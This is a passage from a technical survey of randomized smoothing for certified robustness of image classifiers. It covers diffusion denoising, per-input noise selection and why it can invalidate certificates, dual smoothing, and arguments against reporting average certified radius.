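so σ multiplies any error in the estimate. Hedayatnia and colleagues measured the distance between original and denoised pictures for 3,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that it grew steadily with σ. Carlini and colleagues had already trained classifiers on such pictures with random noise. Hedayatnia's group instead altered the noise so as to increase the classifier's error, and trained on the resulting denoised pictures.

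On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1.0, the ready-made classifier in their comparison reached 23.0%, ordinary training on denoised pictures 42.8% and their own method 46.6%, so most of the gain came from training on denoised pictures rather than from what their method added. They describe their results as state of the art, but a larger classifier that Carlini and colleagues had trained on denoised pictures in 2022 was better at radii of 0.25 and 0.5. The 2025 ImageNet figures are based on only 100 pictures, so each picture counts for one percentage point.

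Diffusion denoising is slow. Carlini and colleagues processed 825 noisy CIFAR-10 pictures per second, so certifying one picture with 100,000 noisy copies takes about two minutes. But one diffusion model works for every σ, so a user can try new noise levels without training another denoiser.

### Pictures restored to the wrong class

A denoiser cannot add evidence about the class. If an ideal observer cannot recover the class from a noisy picture, no classifier can reliably recover it from the denoised one. The denoiser still produces a picture, which may be a plausible picture of the wrong class.

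Suppose two pictures, a and b, are 5 apart. The denoiser that minimizes squared error returns an average of the two, weighted by how likely each is given the noisy copy. If a and b are equally common, this average is closer to b for only a minority of the noisy copies of a, so the majority vote is still for a.

Now suppose b is ten times as common as a in the denoiser's training data. The denoiser then returns mostly b unless the noisy copy is clearly closer to a:

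| σ | Copies of a restored mostly as b |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2% |
| 2.0 | 37% |
| 3.0 | 71% |

When σ is above about 2.3, b wins the vote. The smoothed classifier then misclassifies a but still returns a valid certified radius, and the vote counts alone don't show the error.

Jeong and Shin describe a similar bias in real diffusion models, which can favour a particular class because of the background. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, they found that the smoothed classifier failed on 43.8% of pictures because no class had a majority, and on another 7.6% because a wrong class did. The classifier was right on 98.1% of clean pictures, so the noise and the denoiser must have caused most of the wrong majorities. The 7.6% figure does not separate pictures that the denoiser restored to the wrong class from blurred pictures that the classifier misclassified.

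Noise-trained networks also make confident errors. In the results of Súkeník and colleagues for σ = 1.0, about a third of the pictures that received an answer were misclassified, compared with about one in seven for the diffusion denoiser. The classifiers were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a classifier used with the denoiser more often abstains where a noise-trained network would give a wrong answer.

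Carlini and colleagues suspect that their method does poorly on ImageNet at large radii because the denoiser sometimes turns a noisy picture into one of a different class. They show examples at σ = 1.0 but do not count how often this happens. At a radius of 3.0, their method certified 13.1% of pictures, while the best noise-trained method in their comparison certified 23.4%. Hedayatnia and colleagues later reached 29% at the same radius with the same diffusion model, so a better-trained classifier can make up for at least some of the denoiser's errors.

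Researchers disagree about how to train on denoised pictures that the classifier gets wrong. Hedayatnia's group searches for such pictures and trains the classifier to return the original label. If a picture really shows another class after denoising, this teaches the classifier a wrong label. Jeong and Shin train the denoiser instead, and when a denoised picture clearly shows the wrong class, they do not train the denoiser towards the right one. If two noisy copies of a picture both come out as the same wrong class, their training discourages that answer for one of them, so that the votes split and the procedure abstains. They also added a second change that rewards correct answers, and the two changes together raised accuracy at σ = 1.0 from 48.6% to 52.6%.

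## One noise level for all inputs or one for each

Better training and denoising let a classifier tolerate more noise across a whole dataset, but a single σ is still too strong for some pictures and too weak for others. Several groups have therefore tried to choose σ separately for each picture. The main difficulty has been keeping the certificate valid.

### Why the best σ differs between inputs

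For certification, the best σ for an input gives it the largest certified radius. A picture far from every boundary needs strong noise to get a large radius because of the sampling limit, while a picture in a narrow class region needs weak noise.

In the example of a strip between two parallel planes, the best σ is about 0.3 times the half-width. Suppose three pictures lie at the centres of strips of different widths, and each gets 100,000 noisy copies:

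| Half-width of the strip | Best σ | R at the best σ | R at σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.82 | 1.14 |

The shape of the region matters too. A picture at distance 0.5 from a single flat boundary still gets a radius of about 0.49 at σ = 1.0. A picture at the centre of a strip of half-width 0.5 is just as far from the nearest boundary, but its class loses the majority once σ exceeds 0.74.

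The best noise level varies just as widely among real pictures. *Insta-RS* (Chen, Kong and colleagues, 2021) plots the certified radius of three CIFAR-10 pictures at noise levels σ from 0.25 to 1.0. The radius was largest at σ = 1.0 for one picture, at about 0.85 for another and at 0.25 for the third, which the smoothed classifier got right only when σ was below about 0.6. *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2020) shows one picture with a best σ of 0.37 where the fixed level was 0.5, and another with a best σ of 0.42 where the fixed level was 0.25.

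*Dual Randomized Smoothing* plots the best σ for the CIFAR-10 test set and describes it as varying substantially. The paper's results for fixed noise levels put some limits on the distribution when the choice is between 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0:

- At σ = 0.25 the smoothed classifier is right on 86.6% of pictures, and at σ = 1.0 on 48.0%. At least 38.6% of pictures therefore need a σ below 1.0 to get a correct answer at all.
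- At σ = 0.5, 28.6% of pictures have a certified radius of at least 1.0. With the 10,000 copies used, σ = 0.25 can't certify more than 0.80, so it isn't the best level for any of them.
- At σ = 1.0, 7.3% have a radius of at least 1.75, which neither lower level can reach.

### How choosing σ for each input can void the certificate

A tester who only measures flip rates can use a different σ for each picture. In randomized smoothing, however, σ is part of the smoothed classifier g, so a certificate computed at σ = 0.25 applies to a classifier that uses 0.25 on every input, including perturbed ones. If the system picks a new σ for a perturbed picture, the certificate no longer applies to the classifier in use.

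Suppose "frog" fills a strip of half-width 0.5 and everything else is "truck". The system tries σ = 0.25 and σ = 1.0 on each input and keeps whichever gives the larger radius. With exact vote shares, two nearby inputs get these results:

| Input | At σ = 0.25 | At σ = 1.0 | σ chosen | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, at the centre of the strip | frog, 95% of votes, R = 0.42 | truck, 62%, R = 0.30 | 0.25 | frog |
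| b, 0.2 from the centre | frog, 88%, R = 0.30 | truck, 62%, R = 0.32 | 1.0 | truck |

According to the certificate for a, no perturbation shorter than 0.42 can change the answer "frog". But b is 0.2 away and gets the answer "truck". The certified region for b also contains a, so the two certificates contradict each other.

Cohen's theorem still holds for each fixed noise level. A classifier that used σ = 0.25 everywhere would label both inputs "frog", and one that used σ = 1.0 everywhere would label both "truck". The mistake is to apply these classifiers' guarantees to a third classifier that switches between the two levels. The switch happens 0.18 from a, which is therefore the true distance from a to a change of answer.

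A rule that keeps the label fixed doesn't solve the problem. Alfarra's group starts from a classifier with a fixed level σ₀ and looks, at each input, for a σ that enlarges the certified radius without changing the label. If the search succeeds everywhere, the new classifier gives the same labels as the old one, so it can't be more robust.

For example, suppose the strip has a half-width of 0.7 and σ₀ is 1.0. "Frog" wins at the centre with 52% of the votes, but "truck" wins 0.27 away. Lowering σ to 0.25 at the centre raises the calculated radius there to 0.64, which is a false certificate because that radius includes points where "truck" wins.

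Chen and colleagues state that Cohen's guarantee "remains valid" when each input has its own σ, but they do nothing to keep σ the same for perturbed copies of an input. Their search tries up to 16 levels between 0.25 and 1.0, starting from both ends and continuing while an estimated radius grows, and it took about eight steps per picture on average. For one of Cohen's CIFAR-10 networks, the mean radius rose from 0.555 to 0.634, but accuracy fell from 66.8% to 57.6%.

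Súkeník and colleagues reject these certificates and those in an early version of Alfarra's method. The two-input example supports their objection. The published radii may still indicate how much each picture could gain from a well-chosen σ, but they don't prove that the combined classifier is robust.

### Storing certified regions

Alfarra and colleagues acknowledged the problem in a later version and added a memory of earlier inputs. The system stores every input with its answer and its certified region. When a new input arrives, the system calculates an answer and a region, then compares them with the stored ones:

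1. If the new input lies inside a stored region with a different answer, it takes the stored answer, and its own region shrinks to fit inside the stored one.
2. If the new input lies outside but the two regions overlap and have different answers, the new region shrinks until they no longer overlap.
3. Otherwise the system stores the new result as it is.

In the first example above, suppose a arrives before b. The system stores "frog" with a radius of 0.42, so b also gets "frog", with a radius of 0.22. If b arrives first, the system stores "truck" with a radius of 0.32, and a gets "truck" with a radius of 0.12. The answers are now consistent, but they depend on the order of the inputs.

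This order matters for security because an attacker normally submits only the perturbed picture, and the system may never have seen the original. The memory then has no correct answer to reuse. It only ensures that the original, if it arrived later, would get the same answer as the attacked copy.

Alfarra's group never found two overlapping regions with different answers in its experiments, so the memory changed none of the reported results. The group suggests this is because images are so far apart in high dimensions. CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are at least 2.75 apart, and most certified radii are much smaller than half that distance. Ordinary test images are therefore rarely close enough together for the memory to matter, but an attacker would deliberately submit an input close to another one.

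The gains were substantial, if one accepts this form of guarantee. For networks trained the way Cohen's were, choosing σ for each image raised the best certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 40.1% to 47.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 49.0% to 53.6% on ImageNet. Also using individual noise levels in training raised these figures to 50.4% and 58.4%.

The search for σ added little time. Certifying an ImageNet picture took 136 seconds on average instead of 109.5, and a CIFAR-10 picture 1.8 seconds instead of 1.6. But the memory grows with every input, so each new input requires more comparisons. At one byte per value, a million stored ImageNet pictures would take up about 150 gigabytes. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* criticizes a related method from 2021, which also stores regions with one σ each, for being unable to process inputs in parallel.

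### How slowly σ may change

A system without a memory could let σ vary gradually, so that a perturbed picture gets almost the same noise level as the original. Súkeník and colleagues showed that if the proof uses the same worst-case argument as Cohen's, σ can vary only very slowly in high dimension, because even a small difference in σ is easy to detect from the length of the noise.

On CIFAR-10, noise has a length of about 27.7 ± 0.35 at σ = 0.5 and 24.9 ± 0.32 at σ = 0.45. The two sets of noisy copies form thin shells that practically never overlap, even when both are centred on the same picture. A base classifier could label everything on the outer shell "frog" and everything on the inner one "truck", so "frog" would get all the votes at σ = 0.5 and none at σ = 0.45. The vote counts at σ = 0.5 can't rule out such a classifier, so they can't certify any input that uses σ = 0.45.

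In the theorem, the input to be certified uses σ₀ and gives its winning class a share of at least p_A, while the perturbed input uses a lower level σ₁. The procedure cannot certify the perturbed input, however close it is, if

$$\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0} < \sqrt{1-2\sqrt{\frac{-\ln(1-p_A)}{d}}}.$$

The permitted difference between the two levels therefore shrinks roughly as 1/√d. A slightly sharper version of the theorem gives these lowest usable ratios, with ImageNet pictures at 256 by 256 pixels:

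| Dataset | p_A = 90% | p_A = 99% | p_A = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.994 |

For a CIFAR-10 picture with 99% of the votes at σ = 0.5, no input in the certified region may use a σ below 0.48. On ImageNet the limit is about 0.4975. Meeting these limits is necessary but not sufficient, because shifting the input also reduces the vote share, so an input some distance away needs a σ even closer to 0.5. A similar limit applies to values of σ above 0.5.

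To get valid certificates under these limits, Súkeník's group required that the logarithm of σ change by at most r per unit of distance, where r is a rate, not the boundary distance. At a distance R from the input, σ then lies between σ₀e^(−rR) and σ₀e^(rR). They proved that checking these two extremes is enough, and the certified radius is the largest R for which both pass.

They then let σ grow with a picture's mean distance from its 20 nearest training pictures, assuming that isolated pictures tend to be farther from a boundary. On CIFAR-10 they used growth rates of 0.01 and 0.02. At a rate of 0.01, the mean distance must increase by 69 for σ to double, but no two possible pictures are more than 55 apart, so σ could never double from one picture to another.

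The benefit was correspondingly small. The variable σ gave better certificates than a fixed one at base levels of 0.12 and 0.25, mainly because the sampling limit no longer capped every certificate at the same radius. At 0.5 its certificates were generally worse. Differences in clean accuracy were not statistically significant, and the gap between the best and worst classes barely changed. The researchers couldn't run the method on ImageNet because the calculation became numerically unstable.

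On artificial data designed to suit the method, the gain from variable noise shrank as the dimension grew. In two dimensions, with a rate of 0.2, variable noise raised accuracy from 94.3% to 96.0%. In 400 dimensions, the rate had to fall to 0.005, and accuracy was 62.3% with either kind of noise.

### A cascade of fixed levels

Súkeník's limits apply only when the original and the perturbed input use different noise levels. If σ is chosen from a few fixed values and stays constant throughout the certified region, the worst case is again a flat boundary and Cohen's formula applies. The certificate then requires a proof that σ doesn't change within that region.

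Jeong and Shin's multi-scale smoothing tries the noise levels from highest to lowest. If some class has a certified majority at σ = 1.0, the system returns it. Otherwise it tries 0.5 and then 0.25. A valid certificate at a lower level also has to guarantee that every higher level would still fail to find a majority for perturbed pictures. Without that guarantee, a small perturbation could make the system stop at a higher level, perhaps with a different answer.

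*Dual Randomized Smoothing* criticises this order because it favours strong noise. If a class gets 55% of the votes at σ = 1.0, the search stops with a radius of only 0.13. At σ = 0.25, the top class for the same picture might have had 99% of the votes, for a radius of 0.58. In the strip of half-width 0.5, the cascade would return "truck" even at the centre, since "truck" has a majority at σ = 1.0.

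### Certifying the choice of σ

In dual smoothing, a second network chooses σ, and randomized smoothing certifies that choice as well. Theorem 4.1 of *Dual Randomized Smoothing* covers the case in which the vote shares are known exactly. Suppose the chosen σ is the same for every input within a distance R_σ of x₀, and let R_c be the usual certified radius at that σ. The answer then can't change for any perturbation shorter than

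$$R_{\text{final}} = \min(R_\sigma,\, R_c).$$

Within R_σ, the system behaves exactly like an ordinary smoothed classifier with one fixed σ. The usual guarantee therefore holds up to R_c or the edge of that region, whichever is closer. Outside the region, σ may change in any way.

The theorem gives correct results for the first two-input example. At a, the classification radius is 0.42, but the choice of σ changes at a distance of 0.18, so the final radius is 0.18. At b, the classification radius is 0.32 and the final radius is only about 0.02.

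The paper seems to avoid Súkeník's limits because it keeps σ constant, since Súkeník's worst case also reduces to Cohen's when the two noise levels are equal. The paper instead credits a different kind of proof, based on how quickly vote shares can change as the input moves.

Theorem 4.2 adds sampling error. If R_c is wrong with probability at most α and R_σ with probability at most β, the final certificate is wrong with probability at most α + β. The two errors don't have to be independent. For a total of 0.1%, the procedure is:

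1. The σ-choosing network votes on noisy copies of the picture at a fixed level of 1.0. The winning σ gets a certified radius R_σ, with a 0.05% chance of error.
2. The classifier votes on new copies at the chosen σ. The winning class gets a radius R_c, also with a 0.05% chance of error.
3. The system returns the class and the smaller radius.

Splitting the error allowance barely reduces the certified radius. At σ = 1.0 with 100,000 copies and 99% of the votes, the radius falls from 2.290 to 2.288. With 60% of the votes, it falls from 0.2409 to 0.2401.

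The first step has a more serious drawback. Its noise should be at least as strong as the strongest level available, or the sampling limit on R_σ would cap the final radius. The network therefore has to recognise a picture that needs weak noise using only copies of it with very strong noise.

To train this network, the researchers certified each training picture at every candidate σ and recorded the radii. The training target gives partial credit to values of σ whose radius is close to the best. Another term rewards the network for choosing the same σ across noisy copies of a picture. With this term, the network picks the best σ less often, but R_σ increases. On CIFAR-10, training took about 20 hours on one graphics processor. On ImageNet, measuring the radii alone took about 42 hours on 128 processors.

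Offering more noise levels doesn't necessarily help. Adding 0.75 to the set of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at every radius in the comparison. The researchers suggest that with four levels, the best one is harder to predict and the choice is harder to certify.

Each noise level can also have its own classifier, because the theorem only requires that σ, and therefore the classifier, stay the same throughout the region. The first network then sends each picture to a classifier trained for a particular noise level. In one test, replacing two weak classifiers with stronger ones also improved the combined system.

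### Comparing dual smoothing with a fixed σ

The next table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with 10,000 noisy copies per picture. "Retrained" means the researchers also trained the classifier on denoised pictures at the chosen noise levels. For the multi-scale system, they retrained the denoiser instead.

| Method | R = 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
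| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 28.6 | 19.5 | 11.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-scale, retrained | 76.5 | 39.2 | 28.5 | 21.3 | 16.0 | 11.4 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| Dual | 68.9 | 41.6 | 29.5 | 20.3 | 13.3 | 8.0 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| Dual, retrained | 71.1 | 46.6 | 35.4 | 25.8 | 18.4 | 12.2 | 6.2 | 3.0 |

Retrained dual smoothing beats the multi-scale method at every radius except zero. The abstract of *Dual Randomized Smoothing* gives relative gains of 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. The accuracies in the table imply larger gains of about 19%, 24% and 21%.

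The paper also reports that the dual method takes about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing with a fixed σ. Certifying one picture took 22.6 seconds with the dual method, 14.1 with a fixed σ and 20.2 on average with the multi-scale cascade, so the dual method was only about 12% slower than the cascade. Some pictures needed all three rounds of the cascade, which took 42 seconds.

A fixed σ of 0.5 is harder to beat. It does better than the retrained dual system at every radius up to 1.25, with less computation and no retraining. The dual system does better from 1.5 onwards, and at 2.0 it certifies 6.2% of pictures while the fixed level certifies none. By a rough calculation from the full results, the mean certified radius is about 0.64 for the dual system and 0.61 for the fixed level.

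Part of that small advantage probably comes from retraining. When both use the same ready-made classifier, the dual system is less accurate than σ = 0.5 at every radius up to 1.5, and less accurate than σ = 1.0 from 1.25 onwards. The paper doesn't list results for σ = 0.5 with a retrained classifier, which would be the fairest comparison.

On ImageNet, the dual system chose between 0.5 and 1.0:

| Method | R = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
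|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Dual, retrained | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

At each of these radii, one of the two fixed levels is more accurate than the dual system, but the dual system is a single classifier that does fairly well at all of them. Someone who needs certificates at only one radius would do better with a fixed σ suited to that radius.

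The ImageNet comparison with the multi-scale method is less reliable. The abstract gives gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, but the tabulated accuracies imply 38%, 75% and 69%. The multi-scale results also come from Jeong and Shin's own paper, which used a different classifier, so neither set of figures isolates the effect of how σ is chosen.

### Noise that is stronger in some directions

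Noise can also vary between the coordinates of one picture, for example with more noise on the background than on the object. If s_i is the noise level on coordinate i, dividing each coordinate by its s_i turns the noise into ordinary Gaussian noise with σ = 1. Cohen's theorem then covers every perturbation δ with

$$\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\frac{\delta_i}{s_i}\right)^2} < \Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

The certified region is an ellipsoid, a stretched ball that reaches farther along the noisier coordinates. Suppose half the coordinates have a noise level of 0.25, the other half have 1.0, and the winning class gets 97.7% of the votes. The region then extends 0.5 along the first group and 2.0 along the second. An attacker who can change any coordinate will target the first group, so the guaranteed L2 radius is only 0.5.

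The same region has the volume of a ball of radius 1.0, so the certificate looks twice as large when measured by volume as when measured by guaranteed radius. The appropriate measure depends on which perturbations matter. A region that extends far in the background coordinates is useful if an attacker can alter only the background, but the extra volume doesn't help if any perturbation of a given length is possible.

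For a flat boundary and an L2 attacker, uneven noise makes the certificate worse. Equal noise on every coordinate certifies the full distance r to the boundary when the vote shares are exact. Suppose r = 0.5 and the boundary depends equally on two halves of the coordinates. Using a noise level of 0.25 on one half and 1.0 on the other reduces the guaranteed radius from 0.5 to 0.17. The certified region is then an ellipsoid that still touches the boundary but is much narrower in other directions, where no boundary is near.

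A fixed pattern of uneven noise gives valid certificates because every input gets the same pattern. Choosing a new pattern for each picture brings back the two-input problem, because a perturbed picture may get a different pattern from the original. *ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) chooses a pattern for each picture to maximise the volume of the certified region, and Súkeník and colleagues consider its certificates invalid. Valid certificates would need a proof that the whole pattern stays the same for every perturbed picture in the region, just as dual smoothing needs a proof that a single σ stays the same.

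## Selecting and reporting a noise level

Using a single σ for all inputs is still the simplest way to get valid certificates. For certification, the choice of σ should start from the size of the perturbations that matter. For testing, it should start from the noise level in the inputs the classifier will receive in use, if that has been measured.

### Choosing σ for a required radius

A sound selection procedure for certification has five steps:

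1. Fix the radius R that the certificates have to reach.
2. List candidate noise levels and drop any that can't reach R with the planned number of noisy copies.
3. Prepare a base classifier for each remaining σ and certify a set of validation pictures, which belong to neither the training set nor the final test set.
4. Choose the σ with the highest certified accuracy at R.
5. Certify fresh pictures at that σ, with new noise, and report the result.

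The radius to certify depends on what an attacker can do, so it is worth converting the attacker's per-coordinate limit into an L2 length. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.5 covers every change of up to 2/255 per coordinate, 0.75 covers 3/255 and 1.0 covers 4/255. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports certificates at radii of 0.05 and 0.15 for a system that detects attacks in network traffic. The perturbations of concern there can change each of a set of features by up to 0.05, so their L2 length can reach 0.19 to 0.26. The paper acknowledges that its certificates don't fully cover these perturbations.

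Separate validation pictures matter because the highest of several measured accuracies tends to be inflated by chance. Suppose three noise levels all have a true certified accuracy of 40%, and a researcher measures each on its own sample of 500 pictures. The highest of the three results will be about 1.9 percentage points too high on average. With 10,000 pictures the excess is only 0.4 points, and using the same pictures for every σ usually reduces it further. Cohen and colleagues chose the best σ for each radius from test results, with 10,000 pictures for CIFAR-10 but only 500 for ImageNet.

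Validation also requires the correct labels. Chen and colleagues proposed searching for one shared σ using the test images without their labels. The search maximises the average estimated radius of the predicted class, so confident wrong predictions also raise the score.

If all the candidate levels are tested on one trained network, the search will tend to select levels near that network's training noise. Chen's group found that a network trained at 0.5 had its largest average radius at σ = 0.43, and another trained at 1.0 had its largest at 0.90. Cohen's group fixed σ at 0.5 and varied the training noise instead. Certified accuracy fell when the two differed, and it seemed to fall more when the training noise was below σ than when it was above it. A researcher with one network should therefore try values slightly below its training noise.

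Choosing σ on validation data doesn't weaken the certificates, because σ no longer changes once fresh pictures arrive.

### Three target radii on CIFAR-10

Published test results can stand in for validation results to show how the choice works out. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, compared several ways of training the base classifier at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. One was ordinary training on noisy pictures, with four noisy versions of each picture at a time. Another was CAT-RS, a 2023 method that treats easy and hard pictures differently. The table adds the 2019 results of Cohen's group and the 2025 results for a diffusion denoiser at fixed σ. Each entry gives the best σ, with its certified accuracy and the runner-up's in per cent:

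| Base classifier | R = 0.5 | R = 0.75 | R = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training, 2019 | 0.5 (43; 42 at 0.25) | 0.5 (32; 28 at 1.0) | 0.5 or 1.0 (22 at both) |
| Noise training, 2024 | 0.25 (50.0; 45.7 at 0.5) | 0.5 (34.0; 32.4 at 0.25) | 1.0 (23.8; 23.7 at 0.5) |
| CAT-RS | 0.25 (58.8; 50.5 at 0.5) | 0.25 (48.2; 44.6 at 0.5) | 0.5 (38.5; 31.0 at 1.0) |
| Diffusion denoiser, 2025 | 0.25 (57.0; 49.5 at 0.5) | 0.5 (38.2; 35.3 at 0.25) | 0.5 (28.6; 19.3 at 1.0) |

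For a radius of 0.5, σ = 0.25 is clearly best for the three newer classifiers. For 0.75, the best σ depends on the training method. For 1.0, σ = 0.25 is not an option, because none of these experiments used enough noisy copies to certify that radius with it.

Differences of a few tenths of a point are not meaningful here, because each accuracy has a standard error of 0.4 to 0.5 points from sampling 10,000 pictures alone. When two levels tie at the target radius, the lower one is usually the better choice because it is more accurate at smaller radii. The 2024 noise-trained networks tie at a radius of 1.0, but at a radius of 0 the σ = 0.5 network classifies 68.7% of pictures correctly and the σ = 1.0 network 51.5%.

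### How the number of copies changes the choice

The CAT-RS results for a radius of 0.75 used 100,000 noisy copies per picture, and σ = 0.25 gave the highest certified accuracy, 48.2%. With 1,000 copies, σ = 0.25 can't certify any radius above 0.62, so its certified accuracy at 0.75 would be zero. The best choice would then be σ = 0.5, with a certified accuracy of roughly 42%, interpolated from the published figures.

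More copies can also make a low σ worth considering again. At a radius of 1.0, certification with σ = 0.25 becomes possible above about 218,000 copies. With a million copies, it would certify a picture if no more than 15 of them received another label. The published results don't show whether enough CIFAR-10 pictures would meet that condition for σ = 0.25 to beat σ = 0.5.

Sun and colleagues describe a way to estimate certified accuracy with fewer noisy copies without running the network again. The user calculates the smallest vote share that would certify the target radius with fewer copies, then counts how many pictures had at least that share when measured with 100,000 copies. For one of their networks at σ = 1.0, certifying a radius of 0.5 with 100 copies and 99% confidence takes a share of about 81%. They found that 31.6% of pictures had at least that share, compared with a certified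 accuracy of 36.5% in the full procedure. The result is an estimate because a picture close to the threshold passes in some runs and fails in others.

It is safest to select σ with the same number of copies, confidence level and radius formula as the final certificates. A σ selected with the shortcut p_B = 1 − p_A may be too low for the fuller formula, because the fuller formula helps most at larger σ (*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, 2025).

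### One radius, the whole curve or the average

Certified accuracy at one radius is the right score for a user who needs that radius, but many researchers have no particular user in mind and often report the average certified radius (ACR) instead. ACR is the mean of R over all test pictures, with errors and abstentions counted as zero. It equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius.

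Choosing the σ with the highest average certified radius can give poor results at the radii someone needs, because large radii raise the average even if nobody needs them. For CAT-RS, the average is 0.562 at σ = 0.25, 0.757 at σ = 0.5 and 0.815 at σ = 1.0, so this rule selects σ = 1.0. At a radius of 0.5, that classifier certifies 37.2% of pictures, against 58.8% for σ = 0.25. Among the radii in the published table, it certifies more pictures than the σ = 0.5 classifier only at 1.75 and above.

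Comparing whole curves avoids this problem but often doesn't identify a best σ, because the curves for different σ usually cross. A user who cares about several radii can assign each a weight before seeing the results, then compare the weighted average of certified accuracy for each σ. With equal weights on radii 0.5 and 1.0, the CAT-RS classifiers average 29.4% at σ = 0.25, 44.5% at σ = 0.5 and 34.1% at σ = 1.0, so σ = 0.5 is best.

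### The case against the average certified radius

Sun and colleagues want researchers to stop using the average certified radius altogether. They counted ten papers from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024 that customised the base classifier and claimed the best results. Seven based that claim on the average, although their methods were not more accurate than earlier ones at every radius.

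The first objection to average radius is a theorem that a classifier giving every input the same class can reach any average radius if the user draws enough noisy copies. The copies all get the same class, so each picture of that class gets the largest radius that the number of copies allows. This hardly matters in practice with ten classes, because that radius grows so slowly with the number of copies. At σ = 1.0 and 100,000 copies, such a classifier would have an average radius of 0.38 on CIFAR-10. Matching the 0.534 of ordinary noise training would take about 150 million copies per picture.

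An example with two equally common classes and σ = 1.0 is more worrying. It compares the constant classifier with one that gives the correct class 90% of the votes on every input:

| Noisy copies | Average radius, constant classifier | Average radius, 90% of votes everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice, although the classifiers stay the same. With 100,000 copies, the constant classifier leads by 1.9 to about 1.3, even though it is wrong on half of all inputs.

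This happens because the radius grows steeply as the vote nears unanimity. Raising the correct class's share from 99% to 99.9% adds about 0.7σ to the radius, as much as raising it from zero to 76%. An increase from 10% to 45% adds nothing, because the class still has no majority.

Sun and colleagues then looked for this bias in existing training methods. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, CAT-RS had a much higher average radius than ordinary noise training (0.757 against 0.562), but it was right on fewer pictures at a radius of 0 (62.3% against 68.7%). To show that attention to easy pictures is enough to raise the average, they made three changes to ordinary noise training:

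1. Partway through, they discarded the pictures on which the correct class got too few votes. At σ = 1.0 this removed 42% of the training set.
2. They showed the network pictures with large certified radii more often.
3. They replaced random noise vectors with nearby ones of the same length that made the network err.

The resulting averages on CIFAR-10 were 0.564, 0.760 and 0.844 at the three noise levels, compared with 0.562, 0.757 and 0.815 for CAT-RS. The lead is clear only at σ = 1.0, although Sun and colleagues call the results the new state of the art. At σ = 0.25, their mean over three training runs was 0.561, no better than CAT-RS.

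Sun and colleagues' own results also complicate the claim that a higher average comes at the expense of hard pictures. At σ = 0.25, discarding hard pictures without the other two changes left accuracy at a radius of 0 almost the same (81.2% against 81.3%) and raised it at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The newer methods help users who need large radii. At σ = 0.5 and a radius of 1.0, accuracy rose from 23.7% with ordinary noise training to 38.9% with all three changes. Sun and colleagues agree that the field has made progress, but readers can't tell from the average alone which radii gained accuracy and which lost it.

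They propose two replacements. When everyone uses the same number of noisy copies and the same confidence level, they recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over all values of σ. When these settings vary, they recommend reporting the distribution of the correct class's vote share, measured with many copies. One classifier is better than another if, for every share from 50% to 100%, it gives the correct class at least that share on more pictures. Often neither classifier is better by this standard. Ordinary noise training led at shares between 50% and about 65% at all three noise levels, and newer methods led at high shares.

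The distribution of vote shares is suitable for comparing training methods at the same σ, but not for choosing σ, because a given vote share yields a larger certified radius at a higher σ.

No direct rebuttal seems to have appeared, and practice has only partly changed. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still uses the average certified radius to estimate how much radius a classifier loses with fewer noisy copies. *RRISE* (2026) reports the distribution of certified radii over the dataset. Some of its tables include only pictures on which a class has a certified majority, so every method starts at 100% at a radius of 0, and the tables don't show how many pictures each method failed to certify at all.

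### Curves that combine several classifiers

Taking the best σ at each radius produces a combined curve. For CAT-RS, this curve is at 76.3% at a radius of 0 (σ = 0.25), 38.5% at 1.0 (σ = 0.5) and 22.0% at 1.75 (σ = 1.0). No single classifier has this curve. The σ = 1.0 classifier is right on only 43.2% of pictures at a radius of 0, and the σ = 0.25 classifier certifies none beyond 0.95. The area under the combined curve is about 1.05, while the largest average certified radius of the three classifiers is 0.815.

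Each point on the curve is still useful to someone who fixes the radius first and then builds the best classifier for it, as Sun and colleagues intend. Choosing among the three classifiers separately for each picture would need its own certificate, as in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*.

A report on a certified classifier should include the full curve for the σ that the classifier actually uses, starting at a radius of 0, with errors and abstentions listed separately. It should also state the pixel scale, the training noise, the number of copies, the confidence level, the radius formula, the candidate values of σ, and the pictures used to choose among them.

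Cohen's group also derived a correction for the small share of certificates that may be false. For 500 pictures and a measured certified accuracy of 49%, it gives a lower limit of 48.0% with 99.9% confidence. This limit accounts only for the randomness of the noise. Sampling 500 pictures adds an uncertainty of more than four percentage points either way at 95% confidence.

### Choosing noise for a test

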